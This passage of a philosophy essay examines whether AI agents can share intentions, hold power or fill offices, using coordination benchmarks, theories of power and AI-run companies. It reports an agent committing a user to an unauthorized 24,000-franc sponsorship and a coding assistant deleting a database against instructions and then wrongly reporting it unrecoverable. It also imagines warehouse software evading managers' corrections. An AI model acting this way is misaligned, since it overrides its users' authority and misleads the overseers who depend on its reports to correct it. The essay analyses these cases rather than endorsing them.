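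An AI judge found that agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of rounds. For one pair of models, the researchers then ran games in which each agent could see the other's projects from the start. Misunderstandings about the partner fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%. Abandoned agreements hardly changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%, so knowing what a partner needed evidently did little to make agents keep their word.

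The agents' private notes showed two ways of abandoning an agreement. Sometimes an agent proposed a split and then worked out its order without referring to the proposal, which suggests that the proposal had never become a plan. At other times an agent switched to an order that would benefit it more. This looks more like giving in to temptation, and an agent can only be tempted away from a plan it already has. These figures should be treated with some caution because the AI judge agreed only moderately with human annotators. Yao and colleagues also did not test pairs of people, who break agreements too.

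The models in both studies are now old, and later results are more mixed. In *TeamBench* (2026), which enforces separate roles, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 37.8% of tasks as a team and 35.6% alone, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from working in a team. *MECoBench* (2026) reports that most models did better with a second agent when they could choose whether to cooperate. But in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), the weakest of eleven models succeeded only about half as often when they had to coordinate as when they worked alone, and the best models also did worse.

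Coordination seems to get harder as teams grow. The table compares *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for agents that act in physical surroundings, with a small experiment by Khatua and colleagues on 46 programming tasks.

| Number of agents | Success in Khatua and colleagues' experiment | Average success in *CoCoBench* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 48.8% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 43.1% |

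Strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable in *CoCoBench* as teams grew, so the drop may partly reflect the limits of weaker models.

Neither success nor failure proves whether agents share an intention. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that nobody had told about each other. Each had access to a store of notes, which its instructions presented as a convenience for its own use. When an agent saw another agent's entry in a list, it nearly always went on to read such an entry (in 213 of 215 cases in one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 in the other). The pairs of agents succeeded only through this store.

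This cooperation also depended on an ordinary workflow instruction. Without it, three quarters of the agents that used GPT-6 Astra never saved their own result after finding the store empty. According to the paper, none of this establishes an intention to coordinate. The agents were more like Searle's people in the rain than like the dancers, since each pursued its own task and their actions happened to fit together.

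### Partners by degrees

Young children build towers and play games with adults long before they can reason about what others believe. These would not be joint actions if shared intention required common knowledge of everyone's intentions. In *Intentional joint agency* (2013), the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie proposes a "lite" form of shared intention for such cases, based on *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" and then does their part, without first working out what the others think or will do. An AI agent that started from the team's goal, found the best division of work and did its share would come close to this. It would still have to count itself as part of the "we", and the agents in the shared-memory experiment did not know there was a team.

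A still weaker standard is the ability to hold a conversation. AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, rejects "threshold" views, which require a social agent to have beliefs, intentions and other mental states. He treats social agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and thinks chatbots qualify because they can respond sensibly to unforeseen remarks. In one study he cites, GPT-4 recognized what a speaker was implying 84% of the time, against 86% to 92% for people. So when Omar writes that the surgeons "won't be thrilled" with a certain brand, the AI agent can probably tell that it should look for another. But understanding the hint doesn't commit the agent to Omar's plan, since the supplier's representative could understand it too.

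People may nevertheless treat an AI system as a partner if it talks like one. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Bratman's terms, Heyneman and the agent had the same goal, but their plans did not mesh.

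Yao argues that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The agents adjust to feedback and break a goal into steps, so users trust them and check them less. Yet according to Yao, they have no we-intentions or commitments and cannot take part in common knowledge. Yao's only citation for the last claim is a 2004 paper, written long before today's language models. The Davos case doesn't prove it either, since human employees also exceed their instructions, and we don't conclude from this that they never intended to work with their employer.

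Yao's legal proposal does not depend on settling this. Courts would review the message record to find where the AI agent departed from the plan its user had authorized. If the agent had accepted a two-year glove contract when Ruth wanted one year, the court would mainly need to determine whether it had proposed the longer term to her or chosen it without asking.

Not everyone who works for an organization shares its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical graduate student whose research the United States funds to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and does not care about the space race. Bratman's suggestion about the judge who works only for a salary fits this student, and it would also make membership easier for AI. The AI agent would still need an intention, but only to do its own part, as long as it had that intention because Ruth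 and Omar intended the three of them to buy the gloves.

### A dilemma about status roles

The post of purchasing officer is a status role in Ludwig's sense, so its holder must carry out its function through their own intentional action. Suppose Ruth and Omar retire and the hospital gives the post to the AI agent alone. Suppliers, banks and courts treat the agent's acceptance of an offer as binding, as they did when a person held the post.

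If the AI agent acts intentionally, something that is not a person now holds an office in the hospital. Ludwig's analysis of institutions could still hold, since the only change needed would be to count a new kind of individual among the members. But it would be hard to maintain that only persons hold power. If the AI agent does not act intentionally, nobody fills the role, even though the gloves still arrive under contracts that everyone honours.

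Ludwig could accept that the role is empty and say that the AI agent merely has a function, as a banknote does. The hospital would then buy gloves through it much as a drinks company sells cans through a vending machine. People at the company decided what the machine would sell and at what price, though nobody there intends to sell a particular can to a particular customer. With an AI negotiator, people decide far less in advance. In Ludwig's example of the club, at least the president intended to hire John Smith. The hospital's managers intended that the hospital have gloves, but perhaps nobody intended this supplier, this price or a two-year term.

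Ludwig says that citizenship can be a "hybrid" role, which is a status role for people who accept its rules and something weaker for those who do not. Perhaps the AI agent could also be a purchasing officer in a weaker sense. But a newborn baby can be a citizen without doing anything, whereas a purchasing officer's function is to make purchases. If nobody makes them intentionally, nobody carries out the function as Ludwig defines it.

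Ludwig could instead deny that the AI agent is an agent, by requiring agents to have the rich web of attitudes that committees lack. Bratman agrees that individual people need such a web, but wonders whether every kind of agent does. If Ludwig relaxes the requirement, the AI agent will qualify more easily, but so may the hospital, and individualists wanted to exclude organizations. If Ludwig keeps it, the hospital won't qualify, but a system that can discuss almost anything may. To exclude both, an individualist needs a condition that people meet but hospitals and AI systems don't. Consciousness is an obvious candidate, but the individualist would then have to explain why buying gloves intentionally requires it.

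## Whether an AI system can hold power itself

When an AI agent buys a hospital's gloves and nobody at the hospital chose the supplier or the price, the agent may seem to have some power over its suppliers. Whether it does depends on what something must be like to hold power. The philosopher Seth Lazar has proposed conditions for holding power with computers in mind, while Abizadeh's account is meant for intentional agents in general.

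### Lazar's three conditions

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, is mainly concerned with power-over. One agent can exercise it by making another's life better or worse, by changing the other's options, or by influencing the other's beliefs and desires. Lazar suggests that A very likely has power over B if

- A can substantially affect B
- A is able to do otherwise
- A is not under the effective control of some other agent.

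Effective control is the practical ability to direct, correct or stop something, rather than the formal right to do so. Lazar's conditions are meant to be enough for power when all are met, but they may not all be necessary. For example, a police officer who takes orders from a chief still has power over a driver. An AI system that fails one of the conditions could therefore still hold power, but showing that it does would require another argument.

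Suppose a payroll program deducts an hour's pay from anyone who arrives more than ten minutes late. The program affects the workers, but the employer chose the rule and can change it at any time. Lazar would treat the program as a tool and say that the workers are subject to the employer. Now suppose the programmer has died, nobody else understands the code, and the company cannot pay its staff without the program. Nobody effectively controls the deductions any more, but it still seems odd to say that the program has power over the workers, because it can only apply the rule.

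Lazar does not explain what being able to do otherwise involves. A useful reading is that the system has several ways to act in the same situation and selects one based on a goal. Being able to do otherwise must mean more than producing a different result from a different input, since even the payroll program does that when it leaves a punctual worker's pay unchanged.

The hospital's AI agent, which I will call the AI buyer, meets this condition more easily. Suppose a small glove maker that sells most of its gloves to the hospital asks for a higher price. The AI buyer can agree, ask for a longer contract in return, or look for another supplier, and the glove maker's survival may depend on which it does. The hospital's managers control the AI buyer if they read its messages every day and can stop a contract before it becomes binding. If it makes 3,000 purchases a month and they see only the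 total cost, they can seldom use their right to overrule it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes the same point about much more capable systems, for which a formal override may be useless if nobody can exercise it.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI systems as already being actors in society. It argues that they shape how institutions treat people, that they act without human intervention at each step, and that outsiders cannot fully predict or control them. But something can be unpredictable without having power. Nobody can predict where a roulette wheel will stop, but the casino can still remove it. A system's built-in preferences, such as keeping users engaged, may also just be its builders' preferences.

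### Chatbots and their users

Lazar regards ChatGPT and Claude as "pretty clear cases" of automated systems that exercise power over their users. They could have a large total effect even if they affected each person only slightly. Lazar gives the example of an evenly divided electorate. Suppose a million people vote independently for X or Y, and a chatbot raises each person's chance of choosing X from 50% to 50.1%. X can now expect 501,000 votes, with a standard deviation of 500, so X's chance of winning rises from about 50% to nearly 98%. By Dahl's measure, which subtracts the probability of an outcome without the chatbot from its probability with the chatbot, the chatbot's power is only 0.001 over each voter but about 0.48 over the result. The effect would be smaller in a real election, where votes are not independent because voters react to the same events.

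A chatbot can thus meet the condition about effects, but the condition about control is harder to meet. Lazar points out that when OpenAI's models refuse a request, such as one for an image with a celebrity's face, they apply the company's terms of service, and that this amounts to "using the model to govern users". In that case the company seems to hold the power, since it could decide to allow such images at any time.

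The company has less control over individual answers. When a user asks whether to leave a job, nobody at the company chooses the answer, and probably nobody there will read it. The company can retrain the model, but this affects only later conversations. We would still say that a clerk in a benefits office has power over applicants, even if the office could dismiss the clerk next week. So the chatbot may have power in a particular conversation even though the company controls its general behaviour.

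However, a lack of control over each answer doesn't show that the chatbot has power. Users can ignore the advice or ask someone else, and a user's leaving the job may not serve any aim of the chatbot's. Lazar's claim therefore seems too general. It would be more convincing about a chatbot that steadily steered its users towards something its developers did not want and could not easily correct.

### Abizadeh's three tests

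Abizadeh holds that an agent must have an aim to have power, because the core of an agent's power is "the capacity to obtain what one might want". Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man has helped to cause the robbery but has not exercised power, because he did not want it to happen. Abizadeh uses three tests for whether an agent has exercised power through its actions.

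| Test | What it asks | What the AI buyer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome | Did the agent favour the outcome? | Goals of its own |
| Intentional action | Did the outcome come about through the agent's intentional actions? | Intentions that guide its messages and purchases |
| Linkage | Does the agent's favouring the outcome explain the intention it acted on? | Intentions that result from its goals |

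The linkage test excludes lucky accidents. Suppose the AI buyer is looking for a way to end a contract and mistakenly sends an order to the wrong address. The supplier takes offence and ends the contract itself. The AI buyer caused an outcome that suits its goal, but the goal does not explain why it sent the order. But the test does not require the agent to intend the outcome. Abizadeh describes a civil servant who cares only about following correct procedure but whose decisions affect many lives. She exercises power over those lives as long as she favours her decisions taking effect.

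To find out whether an agent has an unused power to bring about an outcome, Abizadeh asks whether the outcome would happen if the agent favoured it. Under this version of the welcome test, a chatbot's power depends partly on how its developers control it. Suppose a chatbot came to favour the election of candidate X. If its developers would notice the bias and remove it within a day, X would gain little, so the chatbot does not have the power to get X elected. If they would not notice, it may have that power even if it never favours any candidate.

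But the test makes sense only for something that can favour an outcome. A chatbot whose answers lean towards X only because of the mix of text in its training data is more like the man with the wallet. The bias would look more like a goal if the chatbot changed its arguments whenever users started moving towards Y.

On Abizadeh's account, an agent can have power even if it only obeys someone else. He imagines a tyrant whose only aim is to carry out a religious adviser's directives and who does not care what happens to his subjects. Abizadeh thinks this tyrant exercises immense power. An AI buyer whose only aim was to follow the hospital's instructions could similarly have power over suppliers. On Lazar's conditions, one might attribute the power to the adviser instead. Both seem to have some power, since the subjects would presumably still obey the tyrant if he stopped listening to the adviser.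 The AI buyer has less power than the tyrant if the hospital would switch it off as soon as it disobeyed.

A supervisor can also have power without stepping in. In Abizadeh's example, a farmer needs rain and has a machine that can make it, which the farmer will use if no rain falls. It then rains without the machine, so the farmer has ensured that it rains without causing it. Similarly, a manager who checks every order and would cancel any bad one has power over the orders, even if the AI buyer never places a bad one. A long record without human intervention is therefore poor evidence that the humans have lost control.

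Some power requires no action by its holder. Abizadeh calls it *elicitory* power and gives the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out his wishes before he has expressed them. Only the welcome test applies to this kind of power. If glove makers keep their prices low because they expect the AI buyer to stop buying from anyone who raises them, the AI buyer gets low prices without sending a message. But the hospital wants low prices too, and if it gave the AI buyer this goal and can change the goal, the power is at least partly the hospital's.

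The intentional-action test is the hardest to apply to AI. Abizadeh describes intentional states as "subjective mental states with representational content". If "subjective" means conscious, an AI system without consciousness cannot pass the test, however well it negotiates.

### AI systems and corporations

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) uses a less demanding standard, essentially the one that List and Pettit apply to groups. Corporations and AI systems can both meet it, though List thinks some weaker systems may be better regarded as advanced tools. List also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware.

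List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing intentions to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it has them. Economists explain firms by attributing intentions to them. The glove maker could likewise predict the AI buyer's response to a price rise much better from its goals than from a list of its numerical parameters. List treats this predictive success as evidence of agency but not as what makes something an agent, so a system we can predict this way might still not be one.

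List acknowledges that the comparison between corporations and AI systems fails in one respect. People make up a corporation, but they only create an AI system and give it its features. A corporation's attitudes depend on those of its members, so List and Pettit needed results about voting to show that one cannot simply infer the corporation's attitudes from theirs. An AI system's attitudes, if it has any, are not made up of its engineers' attitudes. List compares the engineers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what the children do as adults. This seems right for a system that its engineers can no longer change, but engineers who can quickly rewrite a system's goals have a kind of power that parents lack.

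Another difference is that an AI system, unlike a corporation, does not have to act through people, who can refuse to carry out its decisions. OpenAI's directors, for example, could not get the company they wanted once most of its staff threatened to leave. Nobody inside the AI buyer can refuse in this way, although it still depends on suppliers, banks and whoever runs its computers. In this respect an AI system's power may be more secure than a corporation's.

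Power may not require a mind that understands or feels anything. If the AI buyer cancels the glove maker's contract, the glove maker loses its main customer whether or not the buyer is conscious. List treats responsibility separately, and says a responsible agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have the information it needs, and control its choices. Many animals act intentionally without meeting these conditions. A reviewer suggested to List that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its staff do, in which case an AI system would lack this source of moral understanding. List replies that another mechanism might provide that understanding. If AI systems became conscious, List thinks there might also be a case for giving them a stronger moral status.

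Lukes ties power to actors whom others can reasonably hold responsible. But a king who can no longer tell right from wrong may not be responsible for his orders, and his subjects still have good reason to fear his power. An AI system's lack of a human-like mind therefore seems to count more against its moral standing than against its power.

### A friendly master

Republican philosophers disagree about what kinds of thing can dominate people. Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only agents can. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) sets a low standard for agency, which something can meet even if it only chooses from a fixed set of plans. Pettit's example is a team of lifesavers with one plan for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer caught in a current. Even fairly simple software might count as an agent by this standard.

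However, Pettit adds that a dominator must be aware of its power to interfere. The payroll program does not represent its hold over the workers. If the AI buyer has recorded in its notes that the glove maker has no other large customer, and uses this in negotiations, it has at least something that works like awareness.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI would dominate us even if it were friendly. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) sets out and criticizes this argument. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once remarked that, if we were lucky, machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow objects that we would still have an owner, however kind. Because a superintelligence could interfere in our choices whenever it wanted to, he argues, we would not be free even if it never wanted to. It would not be enough for the AI to ask what we wanted before acting. Citizens can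 ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them, but Sparrow doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow accepts that we would remain free if the AI were unable to act against our interests. But he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be a genuine agent. Luck answers the second doubt by pointing out that most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. On Pettit's theory, goodwill would not be enough to keep a machine from dominating us, but a built-in inability to act against our interests might be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks that an agent's own character can reduce its domination of others only if it disables the agent as a deep-seated neurosis does.

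Luck mainly objects that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason not to want a perfectly good God to exist. Luck accepts that God and a friendly superintelligence would both dominate us, but denies that this must be bad. Suppose that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten it, and the AI prevents this. Luck thinks this would be better than having an AI that could never act against human interests. The example assumes that the AI judges correctly, though, and Luck is not confident that a real one would. Luck and Sparrow agree that the AI would have power over us, and disagree only about whether we should object to that.

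Republican theorists usually propose to remedy domination by reforming institutions, for example by replacing officials or limiting their mandates. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that this would not work if the domination came from the gap in ability itself between an AI system and people. Legislators can change an independent central bank's mandate, but people might have no comparable way to constrain a superintelligence. The AI buyer does not pose this problem as long as the hospital can replace it.

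According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that people can be inferior only to other natural persons, and that ranking someone below a collective is a category mistake. By the same reasoning, an AI system could have power over people without being their superior.

### Management by algorithm

Other philosophers deny that domination always requires a dominating agent. Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, also rejects accounts that look only at the interaction between two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Gädeke's view with the example of someone who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber has unchecked power for a few minutes, but the law still treats the robber as property,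 so it seems wrong to call the robber the dominator. Pettit, by contrast, thinks a mugger can dominate someone by taking advantage of a passing opportunity.

Warehouses where software has replaced human bosses are a test case. The Encyclopedia describes programs that assign work and generate efficiency targets themselves. If workers miss the targets, the programs cut their hours or dismiss them. Workers typically cannot contest the programs' decisions. Suppose the software raises Dana's target from 100 items an hour to 110, a number nobody at the company chose. She manages 104, and the software gives her one shift fewer the next week.

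Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) argue in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* that algorithms can help owners and managers dominate ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* describes one way this happens, in which workers who turn down too many jobs get lower reputation scores and then fewer chances to earn. On this view, Dana's managers have power over her if they could lower her target or restore her shift, even if they didn't choose the target and don't know her name.

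The managers' power would be weaker if the software resisted correction. Suppose its goal is to ship a certain number of parcels a day, and it finds another way to reach that goal whenever a manager blocks one. If a manager lowers one worker's target, it raises the others', and if the manager caps all the targets, it shortens the breaks. Suppose also that the warehouse can no longer fill its orders without the software, so nobody can stop it without closing the warehouse. Then it is reasonable to say that the software has some power over Dana. If the managers can still reduce the number of parcels, they have power over her too.

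In both versions, a legal right of appeal to someone who could restore her shift would make Dana less exposed to the managers and the software. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, similarly traces domination by AI in healthcare, finance and government to the legal and social conditions in which people use it. Maas says both that the AI systems have arbitrary power over citizens and that developers and deployers make most of the decisions about those systems, so it is unclear who the dominator is. Maas is clearer about why explanations are not enough. A dictator can explain exactly when and why he will interfere, and his subjects still cannot stop him. Dana would gain little from learning how the software arrived at 110 if she could not challenge it.

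Hasan would say that labour law itself dominates Dana. Pettit and Lovett's side can reply that the law only helps others to dominate her, which Hasan calls the facilitation view. This reply is less convincing if Dana is unemployed and every job she could take is in a warehouse like this one. She would already be unable to avoid domination, although no particular boss or program would have power over her yet. But we can criticize the law for leaving her in this position without saying that it holds power. The law has no goals, so it cannot favour anything in Abizadeh's sense. Lazar also sets the power of structures aside, arguing that other concepts can describe how structures affect people's prospects.

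### What an individualist can accept

Individualists can accept most of the conditions in this section, since they already apply them to people. They can agree that a holder of power must be able to affect others, have alternatives, and get at least some of what it favours. Abizadeh's intentional-action and linkage tests come from the theory of individual action. The control condition even supports individualism in many cases, because it attributes a tool's power to whoever can direct the tool.

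The group-agent view sets a low standard for having goals and beliefs, which a company or a robot can meet through its reliable behavior. An individualist can reject this standard and require consciousness or a human mind. The AI buyer would then have no power over the glove maker, even if nobody could control the AI, and losing the contract would be more like losing a harvest to bad weather. But the glove maker can offer the AI buyer a discount or threaten to sell to another hospital, while it cannot bargain with the weather or threaten it.

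An individualist could instead accept the AI buyer as a new kind of individual and still deny that the hospital is an agent. Individualists usually object that a company's power really belongs to its members, but an AI system has no members. The view that only individuals hold power therefore leaves open the possibility that an AI system does. Someone who thinks that only human beings hold power must exclude AI systems, and needs a different reason for doing so than the one that applies to companies.

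## What each view says about organizations staffed by AI

The AI buyer does one job in a hospital that people otherwise run, but some companies give AI much more of the work. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on an amended securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. A tenth of 45 is 4.5, so engineers may also be writing more code themselves than they used to. These figures don't show who decides what the code should do.

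Another of Anthropic's measures, closer to that question, is its own estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from none in February (Huamani, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026). Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. By August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company. Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

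Even when Claude leads, then, a person can still stop the work, and an individualist can say that the power remains with Anthropic's people. But supervision takes time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human code review as the company's new bottleneck and mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

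1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If review makes up a tenth of the work and stays as slow as before, the whole can never become more than ten times faster, however fast the AI is. One scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000. Each piece of work could then take up only a hundredth as much human time as it does now. A company that wants such gains has a strong reason to check less, although checking is how its people keep control.

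The best-known trial of a business run by AI was much smaller. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an older version of Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from another company, Andon Labs, filled the shelves. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told people to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop lost money. Customers could often get a lower price just by asking, so by Abizadeh's test they had a good deal of power over prices, even though Claude formally set them.

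*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) mentions other cases from 2025. In one, AI agents planned and hosted a live event. In another, a coding assistant deleted a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing, then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. These systems are now old, and their mistakes are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But the database case shows that an AI system can have a large effect on a company that nobody there wanted.

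### Replacing a hundred people one at a time

Suppose outside investors own the insurer that refuses late claims, and it has 75 claims handlers, 20 managers and five directors. It replaces these people with AI systems one at a time and keeps all its rules, contracts and policies. Delaware requires directors to be human, so assume the insurer is incorporated somewhere without this rule.

| Who is left | Holder of the insurer's power on the individualist view | On the group-agent view | On the office view |
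|---|---|---|---|
| 99 people and one AI claims handler | The people, mainly managers, directors and investors | The insurer | The same posts as before, one of which an AI system fills |
| Five directors | The directors and investors | The insurer, if its procedures still produce judgements of its own | The same posts, mostly filled by AI systems |
| Two directors, with AI systems in the other three seats | The investors, and the two directors if their votes can still matter | The insurer, on the same condition | The same posts |
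| Nobody | The investors, if they can still step in | The insurer, or the AI system that runs it | The same posts, all filled by AI systems |

The first replacement fits easily with all three views. A customer whose claim arrives on day ninety-five is still refused, as we would expect from List and Spiekermann's argument about robust policies. If the AI handler makes a mistake, a manager can correct it.

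Individualists run into difficulty when the directors are the only people left in the organization. Suppose its AI systems settle 10,000 claims a month. The directors can change the ninety-day rule and reverse any decision they hear about. But suppose one of the systems judges whether a burst pipe was an accident or the result of poor maintenance, and no director hears of the case. When a human handler made that judgement, individualists could say that the handler had some power over the customer. The customer still depends on the decision just as much, but individualists must now say either that the directors have this power, although they don't know the customer exists, or that nobody does.

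In the next case, AI replaces directors on the board. AI directors that run on the same model may well vote alike. The table assumes that they always vote alike, that the board decides by majority, and that all other patterns of votes are equally likely.

| AI directors, out of five | Chance that a given human director's vote decides the outcome | Chance that the AI directors' shared vote decides it |
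|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | – |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |

The number of people left on a board is a poor guide to how much power they have. Replacing one of five directors with an AI leaves the other four with as much voting power as before, but replacing three leaves the remaining two with none, because the three AI directors vote together and form a majority. The two people can still vote, but they can never change a result. If the three AI directors voted independently of one another, each human director would keep the original 37.5%.

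Individualists can still point to the investors, who can dismiss the AI directors. This is a good answer if the investors notice when something goes wrong and can find someone else to run the insurer. If no one else understands how the insurer works, the right to dismiss the directors may give the investors little power.

On the group-agent view, it matters less who the members are, as long as the insurer forms consistent judgements and its staff act on them. But using similar AI systems weakens the case that the insurer has a judgement of its own, because that case depended on directors who disagreed with one another. Copies of one model with the same information would probably agree on each point, and the insurer's conclusion would be theirs. The insurer would then resemble a firm whose founder decides everything, and it would be more accurate to say that the AI system has the power. An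 insurer that used several different models, each with only part of the information, would have a better claim to a judgement of its own.

The office view accommodates AI staff most easily, because an office does not depend on who fills it. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* (2021), Bayern, a law professor, mentions a colleague who was due a pay rise through a bulk computer process. Perhaps no human knew the new figure, but it was still legally binding.

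However, organizations also use posts to check one another. If the claims handler, the manager who hears appeals and the auditor are all copies of one model, the insurer may get only one independent opinion from the three posts. A weakness that makes the handler misread a plumber's report could make the other two misread it too. The same rules would then protect customers less than before, and no one could tell this from a list of each post's powers.

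### A company without members

As long as investors own the insurer, individualists can trace its power to them. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argues that a US company may be able to do without owners too. The argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a common type of business whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. An operating agreement lays down how the LLC makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

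1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a certain piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC could still own property, make contracts and hire a lawyer. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the model law lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list, so Bayern concludes that the founder can waive it.

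Matt Scherer, another legal scholar, objects that an LLC stops being one when its last member leaves. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Scherer also thinks courts would reject a result so far from what legislators intended. Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules let an LLC survive for a time without members. But a court could accept a gap between one member and the next without accepting a company that never has members again.

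Bayern offers other methods in case the courts side with Scherer. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each would still have a member, but no human would belong to either. Corporations generally may not vote their own shares through another company they control, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

The founder could also keep human members and make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs 990 votes, and 20 members have agreed in advance to vote no on everything. At most 980 members can then vote yes, so no proposal can pass as long as the 20 keep their promise. On Coleman's measure, the members' power to act is zero. The software keeps operating under the original agreement.

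This example is harder for individualists than the company with no members, because people belong to it but do not hold its power. The founder had power over how the LLC began, but may now have no more influence over it than anyone else. Judges could dissolve it, and whoever supplies its computers could shut them down. These people have power over the LLC but do not decide whom it hires or what it charges. Individualists must therefore say either that nobody has power over those matters or that the software is an individual that does.

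The memberless LLC is also awkward for the group-agent view, since a company without members is not a group. If the software has goals and pursues them, it may be an agent, but the view's usual argument no longer applies, because it depends on members who vote and disagree.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that Bayern's method could work and considers it very dangerous. LoPucki expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime, because the authorities would find it hard to catch the software and could not punish it. A company would give the software an identity to trade under, and most US states do not ask who controls the companies they register. If one state tightened its rules, the company could move to another. States compete for registration fees, so LoPucki doubts that any government acting alone could control such companies.

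Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that some states have passed laws to accommodate businesses run by code. Wyoming and Tennessee, for example, recognize organizations whose participants govern them through software. These laws do not settle whether an LLC can exist without any members, but they make it harder to argue that legislators could never have wanted software to manage a company.

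### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a type of company run by AI, called an *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to register publicly, whereas Bayern's methods could leave a company with no human owner.

The proposal responds to a practical problem. Suppose Claude makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, the copies consult systems from other developers, and one of them breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time the police arrive, some of the systems no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity an investigator might want to establish. *Thin identity* links an AI system's act to a person who may be responsible for it. *Thick identity* picks out the AI agent itself, meaning a lasting unit with reasonably stable goals,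 so that the law can give it a reason to behave differently.

An A-corp would act through digital keys. Its owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other systems. One copy of Claude might be able to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission against a public register and would not need to know whether it had dealt with the same copy the day before. If a system acted without a valid key, its action would not legally count as the A-corp's.

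In this respect an A-corp closely fits the office view, because whoever holds the key has the authority. But the key determines only legal authority. The copy that broke into the contractor's network would have done so with or without permission, just as guards kept Gerry Adams locked up under an invalid order.

The argument for thick identity is closer to the group-agent view. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore have reason to give keys only to systems that share their goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act as coherent agents that try to avoid fines and lawsuits, which would leave them less to spend on their goals.

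This is plausible for an A-corp that competes with others and can lose everything it owns. It is less convincing where a rich owner keeps covering the losses, or where one successful crime would earn more than the A-corp could lose. Arbel and colleagues propose that the law eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for public business, because they recognize that markets will not be enough. Some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has not chosen to deal with anyone.

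Owners would keep considerable power. If the AI managers pursued goals of their own, the owner could withdraw the assets and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues note that the owner of a profitable A-corp might sensibly let its managers spend part of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. An individualist could regard this as the owner's choice, but if the owner had no other way to keep the business running, the arrangement would look more like a bargain between two holders of power.

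Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that A-corps could come to control much of the economy and leave people with little influence. They answer that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and that voters could ban AI from critical industries. Both answers assume that elected governments could still act against companies that most of the economy depended on.

### The case against legal standing

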